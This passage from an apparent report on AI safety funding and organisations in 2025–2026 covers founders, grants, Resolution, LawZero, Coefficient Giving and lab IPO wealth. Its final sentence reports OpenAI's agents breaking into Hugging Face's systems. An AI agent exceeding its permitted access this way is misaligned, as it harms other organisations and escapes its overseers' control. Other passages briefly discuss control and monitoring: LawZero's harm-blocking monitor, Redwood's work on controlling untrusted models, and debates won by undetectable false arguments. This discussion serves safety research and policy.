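Some of these organisations have done well. Goodfire and Transluce both became assessors for OpenAI. TamperSec, which came out of Catalyze Impact's programme and protects AI hardware from physical tampering, raised venture capital. But founders often get help from several places. Lucid Computing appears twice in the table, and Goodfire received investment and months of office space from South Park Commons, a community for technologists deciding what to do next. Nobody knows how many of these organisations would have started without such help, and a list of successful ones gives little indication of how many fail.

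Incubators also differ in how closely they focus on alignment. "Defensive" technology can mean almost anything that protects people, so Entrepreneur First's programme could produce a medical diagnosis tool or an autonomous weapon as easily as an alignment company. Incubators have most influence over an organisation's direction when they choose whom to accept. After that, the founders and their funders control it, and the incubator may be one of those funders if it has bought shares.

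### Kidd's argument about founders

In November 2025 Ryan Kidd, who helps run the training programme MATS, argued in *AI safety undervalues founders* that the field still gave founders too little respect and support. He acknowledged that being a founder himself gave him a conflict of interest, and called many of his claims "hot takes" with less evidence than he would like.

Kidd wanted the field to grow by a factor of 10 to 100 in eight years, which requires growth of 33% to 78% a year. He estimated that the number of working researchers was rising by about 25% a year, which would multiply the field by only six in that time. Applications to MATS were growing much faster, so he concluded that the field was short of organisations and training programmes to put people to work. Founders can help fill this gap, since one good founder can create jobs for dozens of researchers.

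He thought the field discouraged such people in several ways. People who worry about catastrophe tend to be sceptical and cautious, while good founders tend to like risk. The movements that made AI safety popular grew out of universities and admired original thinkers more than managers. Grantmakers had sometimes deliberately slowed the growth of young organisations, and an influential 2022 memo had warned against trying to build a mass movement. Meanwhile, the frontier labs had doubled or tripled in size every year.

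Kidd considered three objections. The first was that the field lacks good ideas. He answered that several research areas could already absorb more people, and that a shortage of ideas would be a reason to back many different projects and see which succeed. The second was that growth would lower standards. He thought this unlikely, since funders and training programmes can always be more selective. The third was that great founders succeed without help. He disagreed, and wrote that he would have found it hard to expand MATS if he hadn't met the right people at a workshop in the winter of 2021–22.

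A critic with long grantmaking experience agreed that more people should found organisations, but thought Kidd's reasons were weak. If growth were the aim, the critic argued, people could join Anthropic or Google DeepMind, which can absorb a lot of talent. The critic also doubted that funders could keep standards up by rejecting people, because some of those rejected will learn to game the selection or press the field to lower its standards. Kidd answered that he had felt little such pressure at MATS.

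They then argued about whether MATS was getting worse. Its acceptance rate had fallen from 33% in summer 2022 to 4.3% in summer 2025, and Kidd said that mentors' ratings and scores on a coding test had risen. The critic thought the typical participant had clearly got worse, and claimed that half of participants could no longer explain why AI might threaten humanity's existence. Kidd disagreed, but agreed that participants now spent more time on experiments and less on reading about strategy.

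Both could be right, because they were measuring different things. The acceptance rate doesn't settle the matter, since it would also fall if a highly paid career attracted thousands of applicants with little interest in alignment. Better programmers are clearly useful to a lab that wants help with experiments, but less obviously useful to someone looking for founders, who have to decide what is worth working on.

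The critic's best point was that an ordinary startup with a bad idea runs out of customers, while an alignment organisation can go on for years without learning that its research is useless. Founders therefore need their own understanding of the problem, and the critic wanted them to show it by writing in public or to learn from a mentor who has it. The critic expected most young people whom the field encouraged to start companies to end up selling training environments to the labs, roughly as Mechanize does.

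Kidd knew of only two such companies that had come out of AI safety, Mechanize and Calaveras, compared with about 150 organisations that promoted safety. The critic replied that the business had only recently become very profitable, and offered to bet that many more would appear within a year or two. Kidd's count is encouraging, but one company that makes AI agents much more capable could outweigh many small non-profits.

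In April 2026, *Resources for starting and growing an AI safety org* (Robertson, Elverlin and colleagues, 2026) announced a web page for founders. The page put one of Kidd's practical suggestions into effect, after he noticed that he kept sending people the same links. It lists incubators, investors and fiscal sponsors, which are established charities that let a new group operate under their legal status, as Rethink Priorities did for Apollo Research.

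### The Alignment Project

Governments can pay for alignment research without expecting a profit. In July 2025 the UK AI Security Institute opened the Alignment Project with £15 million to fund researchers outside the institute. Its partners included Canada's AI safety institute, the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences, Amazon Web Services, Anthropic and Halcyon Futures. Grants usually range from £50,000 to £1 million, and researchers can also apply for computing power. Even £50,000 is more than the Long-Term Future Fund's average grant in 2022.

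In February 2026 the British government announced that the fund had grown to £27 million and had chosen its first 60 projects, in eight countries. If those projects had received all of the money, they would have averaged £450,000 each, enough to pay a small team for a year or two. The fund also covered fields well outside machine learning, such as economics, cognitive science and the mathematics of what computers can efficiently calculate. It could therefore support university researchers who would not have thought of applying to an AI safety charity.

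These grants pay for research projects, but a founder also has to pay rent, hire managers and keep the organisation running between projects. A grant from the Alignment Project could help a new organisation get started, but the organisation would still need a donor or customers to keep going.

The fund is a government programme, but it is not fully independent of the labs. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, and Microsoft joined as well. That share doesn't let OpenAI dictate which projects the institute chooses, but it gives the institute some reason to keep OpenAI content.

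Ministers have more power than any of the donors. In February 2025 they changed the institute's name from "AI Safety Institute" to "AI Security Institute" and put more emphasis on crime and national security. The Alignment Project opened five months later, so the change didn't end the institute's interest in alignment, but a future government could close the fund or change its purpose. Researchers from the institute's own alignment team later left to found Resolution.

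### LawZero

Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, launched the non-profit LawZero in Montreal in June 2025. It started with about $30 million from donors including Schmidt Sciences, Open Philanthropy, Jaan Tallinn and the Future of Life Institute, a charity that campaigns on the dangers of AI. LawZero wants to build a capable AI system, which most independent organisations avoid.

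Bengio thinks the greatest danger comes from highly intelligent systems that pursue goals in the world. LawZero is therefore working on what he calls Scientist AI, which would explain and predict things without trying to bring anything about. One part would propose theories that could explain the evidence, and another would use them to answer questions, giving each answer a probability. If several theories fit the evidence, the system should report its uncertainty instead of confidently choosing one.

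LawZero also wants to use such a system to supervise ordinary AI agents. Before an agent acts, Scientist AI would estimate the chance that the action causes serious harm, and block it if the chance was too high. If the limit were 1 in 100,000, an agent that took a million actions, each just under the limit, would still cause serious harm about ten times on average. An agent that acts often would therefore need an extremely strict limit, and the estimates would have to be accurate even for very rare events.

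Someone could also make a system without goals part of one that has them, by repeatedly asking it which step is most likely to achieve a goal and then carrying out that step. LawZero's approach therefore depends on controlling who can use the system as well as on how it works inside. A much better predictor would also be a capabilities advance, whatever its builders wanted it for. For now LawZero's budget limits the risk, since $30 million is less than the $50 million or so that Hobbhahn thought an organisation would need to train a model near the frontier. If the research goes well, LawZero will need much more money and will then face the same pressures that turned OpenAI towards investors.

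As a non-profit, LawZero has no shareholders who could sell it to a lab. Its board controls its direction, Bengio's reputation gives him much influence, and donors can refuse to renew their support. LawZero has several donors, so it can survive losing one. But Open Philanthropy and Tallinn already funded much of the field, so a new non-profit without a founder as famous as Bengio would probably still have to apply to the same few funders.

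## 2026: Resolution, a large non-profit that chose to stay outside the labs

In June 2026 seven founders launched Resolution, a non-profit in Berkeley that is the largest attempt so far to do alignment research outside the labs. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, had worked on RLHF at OpenAI, led the Sparrow chatbot project at DeepMind and then become chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute. Jacob Pfau and Alex Holness-Tofts came from the institute's alignment team, which had run the Alignment Project. The other four came from Timaeus, a research group that uses singular learning theory, a branch of mathematics, to study how neural networks change as they learn. One of them, Daniel Murfet, had given up a tenured university post in pure mathematics to lead research at Timaeus.

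The founders first called their organisation Sequent. Two weeks later, Irving announced in *Geoffrey Irving's Shortform* that it would become Resolution, because a friend had just started a company called Sequent.

Resolution aimed to have 40 to 80 staff within two years, compared with METR's roughly 31 technical staff in the 2025 count. But Resolution's first staff came from two organisations that already employed alignment researchers, so its launch added few people to the field.

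Resolution set out to raise $100 million to $150 million. In July it announced $160 million from Coefficient Giving, six weeks after their first conversation. Pirate Wires (2026) quoted Alexander Berger, the foundation's chief executive, calling it "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet". The grant is more than twice what the foundation spent on AI safety in all of 2022, and about a hundred times its first grant to Apollo Research.

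Only $108 million of the money is certain. The other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power Resolution needs. Sixty staff at an average of $600,000 each would cost $36 million a year, so the $108 million would last three years with nothing left for computing power.

### What Resolution wants to find out

The labs mostly look for faults in a model and then correct them. Resolution's founders doubt that this can give anyone good reason, before training a superintelligent system, to expect it to be safe. They want to know why good behaviour in tests should carry over to situations that nobody can test.

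Part of the answer might come from a better scientific understanding of how neural networks learn, and part from an asymptotic guarantee, a proof that a training method makes unsafe behaviour acceptably rare given enough training time and data. Mathematicians have such proofs for some simpler learning algorithms but not for neural networks, and Resolution doesn't expect to find one. It hopes to prove guarantees under simplifying assumptions, then change real training methods to fit those assumptions more closely.

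Irving has disagreed with Dario Amodei about this since they worked together at OpenAI. Irving told 80,000 Hours that in 2018 or 2019 Amodei expected a model trained on good behaviour to keep behaving well when developers made it much larger. Irving expected something to change once models became more capable than the people supervising them. He gave the example of Sparrow, which had learned to avoid racist remarks when answering factual questions but wrote horribly racist poems when his team also taught it to write poetry. This is weak evidence about today's models, which Irving accepts may generalise better, but he thinks the labs rely too much on such generalisation.

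A better example of what Resolution is looking for comes from experiments that Beth Barnes ran at OpenAI before she founded METR. Two people debated a physics question in front of a judge who didn't know the answer. A debater could win by making a long, complicated, false argument whose mistake neither debater could find. The honest debater could say only that something seemed wrong, and the other could reply that a real mistake would be easy to point out.

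Irving says nobody has a good solution. He expects the same problem to affect other kinds of scalable oversight, in which AI systems help people supervise AI that is too capable for them to check alone. Barnes found the problem using only people, so this kind of work doesn't always need a lab's computing power or its newest models.

### Why the founders stayed outside

The founders considered joining a lab, which would have given them better access to models, stronger security and a view of how the company trains its systems. They gave two reasons for staying independent.

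One was that "we might need to yell". If they find mostly obstacles to alignment, they can warn people more loudly from outside the labs. Irving later said this had made publishing obstacles sound like a last resort, when he wants Resolution to publish them all the time, along with its successes. In some areas of mathematics, the best-known results show that a whole approach can't work, and he hopes to bring that attitude to alignment.

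Irving also thinks that AI companies should already have slowed down, and that persuading fewer than ten people, mainly company and national leaders, would be enough to make it happen. A lab's chief scientist would find it much harder to say this in public.

The founders also chose to stay outside the labs because they think safety research there has narrowed to too few ideas, nearly all of them experimental. Someone who joins a lab to work on a different idea might still get drawn into urgent work on the next model. Irving thinks the labs neglect theory because experiments have worked so well for them. The founders admit that Resolution could narrow in the same way and want to prevent this by supporting several approaches from the start.

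Irving goes further and says that many safety researchers at the labs should leave for governments or non-profits. He argues that a large team gains less from one more researcher than a small one does, though he accepts that it would probably be bad if they all left. Irving is recruiting, so he has an interest in this conclusion, but it fits the evidence that experienced people are harder to replace at non-profits.

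### Why it is big, and how it is organised

The founders hope that progress in one area will fill gaps in another. Murfet's theory might show when during training a small change has the most effect on a model, and research on oversight might show what change to make. If superintelligence is three years away, separate organisations that share ideas every six months can do so only six times before then.

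A large organisation can also share costs. Labs may give their strongest models only to groups that can keep them secure, and ten small groups would each have to pay for that security. Finally, donors may find it easier to give a large sum to one organisation than to choose among many. If its first projects go well, Resolution wants to raise $1 billion or more, at least ten times its initial target.

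Size could also make Resolution slow and uniform. It therefore has a federated structure, in which a few research directors choose their own direction, hire their own teams and report to Irving. Its chosen areas include learning theory, scalable oversight, philosophy, and the personalities that models pick up from their training data.

Resolution's Agent Foundations team, which continues the kind of theory MIRI used to do, is the clearest sign that a large non-profit outside the labs can attract unusual researchers. In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, Jeremy Gillen listed the first members as Gillen, Abram Demski, Sam Eisenstat, Scott Garrabrant and Kaarel Hänni. Gillen wrote that joining was not an endorsement of Resolution's other work. Gillen also wrote that delaying or stopping the race to superintelligence generally mattered more than technical safety research, a view that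 would make a lab an odd place to work.

### Pay, grants and publication

Resolution says it pays well above the norm for non-profits and universities, but will not match the value of shares at a frontier lab. Its *Research Scientist, Philosophy Program* lists five salaries, from $236,000 to $930,000. People who can run a well-defined project usually start at $236,000 or $346,000, and those who can lead a larger area at $451,000. The Alignment Research Center, another non-profit that works on theory, offers most people $150,000 to $400,000, according to *Researcher (expression of interest)*.

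| Employer | Advertised salary | Company shares |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution, philosophy team | $236,000–$930,000 | No |
| METR | $286,000–$503,000 | No |
| Alignment Research Center | $150,000–$400,000 for most people | No |
| Anthropic, alignment team | $350,000–$500,000 | Yes |

Resolution pays most researchers about as much as METR does. Even someone who leads a research area would earn less than half of the roughly $1 million a year, including shares, that a typical frontier lab researcher gets. Resolution's top salary is close to $1 million, but anyone good enough to earn it could probably get much more than that at a lab.

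The $108 million includes a small budget for regranting, which Resolution plans to spend on good alignment research elsewhere and on shared services that the field depends on. The founders have also promised to encourage donors to support smaller organisations. These steps may partly make up for a big organisation's fundraising advantage, though regranting also means Resolution will be choosing grants for groups that compete with it for staff.

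By default, Resolution publishes openly and quickly, subject to a dual-use review, which checks whether a result could do harm as well as good. Under MIRI's 2018 rule, by contrast, staff had to make a case for releasing a result. Resolution didn't explain in its launch announcement who does the review or what would make a result fail it. These details matter because one of Resolution's main aims is to find general insights into how neural networks learn, which the interpretability researchers in 2023 considered the riskiest kind of result to publish.

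Resolution has ruled out large training runs. It will spend its computing budget on using existing models and on small and medium-sized experiments, so it won't directly add another powerful model to the race. But it also can't test its methods at full scale. Irving hopes to show in a simplified setting that one training method fails and another works, and then persuade a lab to try the better one on a real model.

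### Automation as an answer to the shortage of people

Even with 80 staff, Resolution would be tiny compared with a frontier lab. The founders hope to make up for this by having AI systems do much of the work. *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* gives the general argument, which is that alignment may need a lot of work quickly, and human researchers are few and slow. The first goal would be AI that can safely do alignment research as well as the best human experts, without having to be superintelligent.

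Resolution is starting with a more modest plan, in which its staff would come up with definitions and questions, while AI systems would suggest theorems, try to prove them or find counterexamples, and run experiments. Much of the early work will be ordinary engineering, such as writing instructions for coding agents and having one company's model check the work of another's.

The founders think theory is easier to automate than experiments, because a computer can check a proof and models do best on tasks with checkable answers. The improvement in coding agents since late 2025 and AI's success in mathematics encouraged them. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a famous conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart.

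Checking a proof doesn't show that it proves the right thing. Suppose an AI system proves that debate makes models honest, on the assumption that an honest debater can always find the mistake in a false argument. The proof could be correct and still be useless, because Barnes's experiments found that the assumption can be false. The founders recognise this, and say that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics.

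Resolution wants to use theory and experiments together to catch errors. If each method catches 90% of false results and they miss results independently, 1% will get past both. If they tend to miss the same ones, the figure could be as high as 10%. Such overlap is quite possible when the same AI model helps with both methods.

### What AI researchers could do by late 2026

An August 2026 study by Anthropic is good evidence that AI can already do some alignment research. AI agents developed methods to reduce ten alignment failures in small models, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods worked on a test the agents had not used during development, in longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They also largely preserved the models' general abilities.

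For comparison, 28 experienced researchers each had up to eight hours to develop methods for the same tests. Their methods did worse than the agents' best ones, and giving the agents human ideas to start from didn't help. People who worked on the problem for months might have done better. Even so, a small organisation could use agents like these to run far more experiments than its staff could alone.

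The study also affects the dilemma of the researcher with a fix for sycophancy. If AI agents can find such fixes, a lab won't wait long for one, so keeping a fix secret will delay both the harm and the benefit less.

However, the agents worked on failures that researchers had already defined and could measure. Deciding what to study is harder. Resolution's founders wrote at the launch that people learn through long experience and close mentoring which theorems are worth proving and which experiments are worth running. They believe machines can learn this too, but said current models were certainly not yet as good at it as the best human researchers.

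The OpenAI model that disproved Erdős's conjecture had a well-defined problem to work on, so its success doesn't show that AI can choose good problems. For now, Resolution will need experienced people to choose what its AI systems work on.

### Why automated alignment may fail

The founders cite a paper on how their plan could go wrong, *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Bowkis and colleagues. AI systems make mistakes even when they aren't trying to deceive anyone, and in research that depends on judgement, some of those mistakes are very hard to catch. An organisation that produces a hundred times as many results could therefore gain false confidence as well as knowledge.

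*Can we safely automate alignment research* gives some reason for optimism. Companies that automate other kinds of research will also have to check work that is hard to evaluate, so they will spend a lot on solving the problem. The paper also distinguishes checking the research from checking the AI system that produced it. A reviewer who can't follow an argument may still have good reason to trust or distrust the system that produced it.

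Irving thinks alignment is harder to automate than capabilities research because a mistake in aligning a superintelligent system could leave nobody able to try again. A company that makes a mistake in capabilities research gets a weak model, notices sooner or later and tries again. In his example, each kind of research fails 20% of the time. The capabilities team loses one generation of models in five on average. If every alignment failure were final, the chance of getting through three generations safely would be about 51% (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

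Resolution could also do harm by succeeding, because a system that automates alignment research might automate capabilities research almost as well. Resolution also wants to collect data that would give models better research judgement, which any lab would find useful. Gillen worried about this before joining, but thought it most likely that Resolution would only try to make good use of existing models and would avoid automation research that might improve AI's general abilities.

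That limit would help a lot if Resolution kept to it. Better instructions for existing models would probably add little to the labs' own work on automation. A method for teaching models research judgement would be much riskier, because few people know how to do it.

### Competition for people

The founders admit that Resolution may worsen the shortage of senior researchers, because it may recruit the experienced people the field needs to found new organisations. They wrote that the lack of such people is one obstacle to spending the field's new money. Resolution also has several competitors. The Alignment Research Center is expanding, and the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence, or RESI, wants to make AI safe by design using ideas from cryptography and other fields. In November 2026 several researchers left Google DeepMind to start Sampura Research, a non-profit that works on scalable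 oversight, according to Simplify's *Coefficient Giving*.

Irving's main answer is to recruit mathematicians, physicists and computer scientists who have never worked on alignment. This would increase the number of alignment researchers instead of moving them between employers. The approach is plausible for theory, where a good mathematician may need little experience of training large models, and Murfet has already moved into alignment this way.

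One hiring decision showed a difficulty with this plan. Resolution offered a well-known alignment researcher a job, then withdrew the offer because of his public political opinions. By his account, the leadership feared that his opinions would put off other recruits, and Irving in particular was worried about academics new to the field. The researcher thought the decision made Resolution a worse place for open-ended research, and worried that its automation work would speed up capabilities. Some commenters agreed that a group looking for original ideas should tolerate controversial colleagues. Others thought Resolution was right to worry about losing several good people to hire one.

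The plan does little for junior researchers. Resolution said at its launch that it did not expect to hire people who still need a lot of mentoring, and that this might leave them with fewer opportunities. Even 80 jobs for beginners would have employed only about 3 or 4% of the year's expected graduates from training programmes. But organisations that train nobody will eventually run out of senior people to hire. Gillen's team plans to take on interns and junior researchers later, and MATS lists Holness-Tofts as a specialist in founding organisations and building the field.

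By November 2026 Resolution had between 11 and 50 staff and was advertising five jobs, according to Simplify's *Resolution*. That page gets some of the organisation's history wrong, so its figures are only a rough guide, and they don't show whether Resolution can hire enough senior researchers to receive the rest of its grant.

### Dependence on one funder and on the labs

Coefficient Giving is initially Resolution's only funder. If the foundation lost interest, Resolution would struggle to find another donor able to replace $108 million. The founders want to raise money from several sources once they have results, but some likely donors made their money from AI companies. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Coefficient Giving's next wave of money also depends on AI companies going public. Resolution may therefore come to rely indirectly on the success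 of the companies it wants to be free to criticise.

Resolution already relies on the labs for its tools. The founders named OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code as examples of tools their staff would use. If a lab keeps its best model private for six months, its own safety team can automate research with that model while Resolution has to use an older one. Good security may persuade a lab to share the model, but the founders warn that the decision may not always be the lab's alone. If a government forbids the lab to give outsiders access, for example, more money won't help.

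## 2026: abundant money, much of it from the labs

Resolution's grant was the largest of many in a year when Coefficient Giving promised far more money for AI safety than ever before. It committed $168 million to technical safety research, security and building up the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025, according to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. By September 2026 it was on course to pass $1 billion for the year. In August it committed $352 million, slightly more than in the whole of 2025.

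These sums are promises, so the recipients will spend much of the money in later years. They also cover computer security and training programmes, so only part pays for alignment research. The growth is still enormous compared with 2022, when the same foundation spent a little over $70 million on AI safety.

### Larger grants, decided faster

Coefficient Giving has reason to give money quickly, because its staff think AI that transforms the world may arrive within a few years and expect many new donors to enter the field. The foundation thinks money is worth more to organisations now than in two years, because they need time to hire and plan.

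It has therefore simplified its approval process. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigates it. Grantmakers spend less time on each investigation, and they encourage successful organisations to ask for more money, including for computing power and salaries that can compete with the labs'.

The quickest example is a first grant of $10 million to Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, for an institute that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. The foundation approved it 12 days after the first conversation. That was enough time to check that he was serious but hardly enough to learn how much mathematicians can contribute to alignment, so the grant is partly a way to find out.

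Two older organisations also received far more than before:

- **Redwood Research** should get more than $70 million over two years to expand its work on controlling untrusted models.
- **Epoch AI** should get $68 million over three years, more than double what the foundation gave it in the previous four. It plans to roughly triple its capacity.

Press reports give a different figure for Redwood. Stan writes that it "runs on a $36m grant". The $36 million is most likely one year's share, because two such years make $72 million. Redwood's job listing showed at most ten employees, and $36 million a year would pay more than 40 people even at the top of its advertised salary range. Redwood must be planning to grow several times over, spend heavily on computing power, or both.

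The Epoch AI grant pays for measuring and forecasting AI progress, which helps alignment researchers only indirectly. The foundation was willing to more than double its support after three of Epoch AI's staff left to found Mechanize. If all the money for Resolution, Redwood and Epoch AI counts towards the 2026 total, those three organisations account for nearly $300 million of it.

### Project Tailwind

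In September 2026 the foundation also began looking for people to start new organisations. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* compares AI with industries that had disasters and then built institutions to prevent more, such as accident investigators in aviation and independent auditors in banking. AI had almost nothing similar until recently.

The project wants "philanthropic founders", meaning people who can build an organisation from nothing to do something useful that no market will pay for. This excludes most alignment startups, whose founders hope that customers will pay. Besides funding, the project offers founders workshops and days to present their plans. It also employs talent scouts and pays a bounty to anyone who refers a successful founder.

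In May, Luke Muehlhauser, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, had already given examples of the gaps. Writing as lukeprog (2026) in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, he called for credible public scorecards of AI companies, more specialist auditors to examine their models, and better technology for checking whether countries or companies keep an agreement about AI. He also wanted better ways to monitor the reasoning that models write out before they answer. Only some of this is alignment research, and the rest would mostly help outsiders judge and restrain the labs.

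The foundation thinks staff at frontier labs are especially likely to do more good by starting something of their own. They know how companies train models, and METR has struggled to find applicants with that knowledge. Many also have enough money from shares to risk giving up a salary. But a founder who keeps those shares has an interest in the former employer's success, which would be awkward for an auditor. Recruiting founders from the labs also takes experienced people away from the labs' own safety teams, and the foundation has evidently decided that they are more useful outside.

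Project Tailwind was three months old in early December, too young for anyone to judge what its founders achieve.

### A shortage of people to choose grants

In 2023 Ajeya Cotra chose technical safety grants alone at the same foundation. The foundation now has several teams, but still describes staff time as the main limit on its work. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, guessed that 30 to 60 people worldwide worked as AI safety grantmakers. If they distribute $1 billion a year between them, each has to find good uses for an average of $17 million to $33 million a year. Muehlhauser told applicants that a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and perhaps more than $100 million.

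Much of the difficulty comes from a change in what grantmakers do. Creating an organisation takes them much longer than assessing a written proposal, because they have to work out what the field lacks, design a project to supply it, persuade someone capable to run it and help that person get started. Muehlhauser's colleagues closed one of their open calls for proposals to make time for this. A researcher with an unusual idea and no contacts then had one fewer place to apply in the year money became abundant.

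Scott Alexander thought funders could use the money despite a lack of staff. He named five organisations, including METR, Apollo Research and MATS, that he thought could each use another $10 million. He also noted that the Survival and Flourishing Fund hires people temporarily, gives them a month or two to look into applicants, and moves millions of dollars on their advice. He argued that Coefficient Giving could do the same if this method works, and that the Survival and Flourishing Fund should stop using it if it doesn't.

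Muehlhauser replied that an organisation can have room for more money for several reasons. It may be waiting its turn for a review, or have found new uses for money soon after its last grant. Extra spending may do some good, but less than Coefficient Giving could achieve elsewhere. The organisation may also be trying to depend less on the foundation, whose money is easier to get than anyone else's. A commenter added that the foundation had already funded almost all of Alexander's examples, most of them within the past year.

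The reply explains why well-known groups can still be short of money, but it only partly answers Alexander. Two of the four reasons are delays that a temporary reviewer could shorten. The last reason suggests that established organisations most lack a second large donor, which hiring more people at the first one doesn't provide.

Marcus Abramovitch, another commenter, doubted that there was a shortage. He extrapolated the 2025 headcount to about 1,400 people and assumed 50 grantmakers, or 28 people for each. That seemed few to him, since many of the 1,400 work for labs or companies that need no grants, and many grants are simple renewals. A Coefficient Giving employee replied that the useful comparison is with the number of people who could be working on AI safety if someone funded them. Abramovitch was not convinced, and argued that if money is plentiful and projects are scarce, perhaps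 some grantmakers should run projects instead.

He has a point, because every capable person who becomes a grantmaker is one fewer possible founder. The foundation answers that a good grantmaker can recruit several founders in a year. This is plausible for someone with a wide network, but the foundation has not published how many organisations each grantmaker has helped to create, or how many of those would have started anyway.

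The foundation could also investigate less before making grants. One reader who had worked at an incubator asked why it did not accept lower standards of proof, and Hazell replied that grantmakers' standards were already lower than a year earlier. This makes sense while so much money is unspent, but it increases the chance of funding something harmful. Another commenter cited the 2017 grant to OpenAI, which the foundation made after a good deal of thought, as fairly terrible in hindsight.

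One applicant, by contrast, complained that organisations in the field constantly announce a desperate need for people, encourage anyone in doubt to apply, and then reject nearly everyone. Muehlhauser said that his team had successfully hired people straight from university, though a reader later claimed that they had all attended Harvard or Oxford. The foundation extended its deadline in May because too few people had applied. Employers can struggle to hire while applicants struggle to find work if employers all want the same small group of candidates and everyone else competes for the remaining jobs.

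### Money from Anthropic and OpenAI

Most of the new donors Coefficient Giving expects own shares in AI companies. Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. Its seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares. In February 2026, when Anthropic was valued at $380 billion, one estimate put those pledges at $37.8 billion. The same stake would be worth about $149 billion at the November valuation, ignoring any shares Anthropic has issued since February.

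Anthropic will also put 5% of its shares, worth $75 billion at the November price, into a public benefit fund. This may do little for independent alignment research. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Bradley Olson, 2026) reported that Anthropic plans to continue much of its public-benefit work, including research on AI safety and interpretability, inside the company. The fund is for other kinds of giving, and the company gave the example of helping people whose jobs AI affects. Anthropic will own the fund outright, so it will decide whether any outside safety group gets money.

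Employees are a more promising source. Anthropic has matched its early employees' donations three to one, so an employee who donates $1 million in shares can direct $4 million to charity. About half of its staff take part in donation matching. Many of its early employees joined because they worried about AI, and they know which safety groups do good work.

The non-profit OpenAI Foundation appoints OpenAI's board and owns 26% of the company, a stake worth about $130 billion by Olson's figure. An alignment group with a grant from the foundation therefore takes money from the body that controls a frontier lab.

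Alexander Berger of Coefficient Giving expects wealth from AI to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy once both companies have listed. Stan reports that Berger compared this with the yearly spending of four or five Gates Foundations. His projection covers giving to every cause. If 1% went to AI safety, that would be $400 million a year, more than Coefficient Giving committed in 2025. But many other charities will also ask these donors for money, and nobody knows how many of the donors will care about alignment.

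Some companies offer help in kind. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, offered researchers up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, its service for further training of open-weight models (*Announcing Safety Research Grants*, 2026). One of its suggested projects is an experiment in differential progress, testing whether extra training can make a model much better at defending computers but hardly any better at attacking them. Credits like these can't cover a salary, but they are useful to researchers who already have one.

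### What a fall in the labs' value would do

By the summer, staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were worried about losing their new wealth. At nearly every meeting, they asked financial advisers what would happen to their money if the AI boom was a bubble, according to The News International's *AI bubble fears hit OpenAI, Anthropic employees* (2026). In July, AI and chip stocks fell rapidly for a couple of weeks. According to Newcomer's *The abrupt fall of Situational Awareness*, this exposed how fragile the boom was and how much it relied on debt.

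In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Austin Chen (2026) asked how likely the leading labs were to lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years, and how that would affect safety funding. Chen wrote the questions for an October strategy meeting and collected comments from about five people. One commenter reported a 10% estimate from the AI model Claude, but would have guessed higher. The estimate is informal, but even a 10% chance is high enough that an organisation has reason to plan for it.

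The table applies an 80% fall to the sums above.

| Source | Value in late 2026 | After an 80% fall |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic founders' pledges | about $149 billion | about $30 billion |
| Anthropic's public benefit fund | $75 billion | $15 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation's stake | about $130 billion | about $26 billion |

The remaining money would still be many times what the field spends now. Anthropic would be worth $300 billion, compared with roughly $40 billion in 2024. The collapse of FTX was worse in this respect, because it destroyed nearly all of the donor's fortune. The danger in 2026 comes more from how quickly organisations have grown. They are hiring people and renting computers, expecting donations to keep rising.

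Suppose a non-profit spends $20 million a year, half of it from Coefficient Giving and half from Anthropic employees. If the employees' giving falls by 80% along with the value of their shares, the non-profit loses $8 million, or 40% of its budget. With a year's spending in reserve, it could cover the gap for two and a half years. Without a reserve, it would have to dismiss perhaps two in five of its staff. If Coefficient Giving then renewed its grant at half the size, the non-profit would be left with $7 million, about a third of its original budget.

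Such a double loss is quite likely, because the field's main donors have similar investments. Chen suspects that Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, Coefficient Giving's main donor, are also heavily exposed to AI. Both invested in Anthropic's first large funding round. If a charity has grants from Moskovitz, Tallinn and a group of lab employees, a fall in AI shares could reduce all three sources of money.

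*AI stocks could crash*, an older forum post, considered a milder case in which donors' wealth halves. It predicted that funding would tighten noticeably, though probably less than in 2023, and advised every AI safety organisation to have a plan. Organisations' budgets have since grown much larger, so the same fall would now do more damage. The post also predicted that people who had warned about AI would look foolish for a while, making new laws harder to pass. Another writer argued that a crash would instead distract AI companies and reduce their political influence, giving campaigners their best chance to restrict them.

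One of Chen's commenters thought the loss might not matter much, because money for AI safety is worth less if AI progress has stalled. But a crash doesn't always mean slower AI. Chen pointed out that a government might shut Anthropic down in favour of a competitor. Anthropic's staff would then lose the wealth they had planned to give away while another company kept building stronger models, so safety researchers would have less money without gaining any time.

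Donors can reduce the risk by selling some shares now and investing the money elsewhere, as some lab employees are doing. They can also give several years of funding at once, as Coefficient Giving did for Epoch AI. Saving money for later helps only if the donor sells the shares first. After the collapse of FTX, a commenter regretted that more of its money hadn't been put aside, but any money kept in FTX shares would have been lost too.

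### How donors can influence the field

An organisation may also become less willing to criticise the companies that made its donors rich. Stan writes that independent scrutiny of frontier AI is turning into "a derivative of frontier AI valuations", meaning that the budget for it rises and falls with the labs' share prices. His example is Redwood, which a grant from Coefficient Giving keeps running. OpenAI brought Redwood in to help investigate how OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face.

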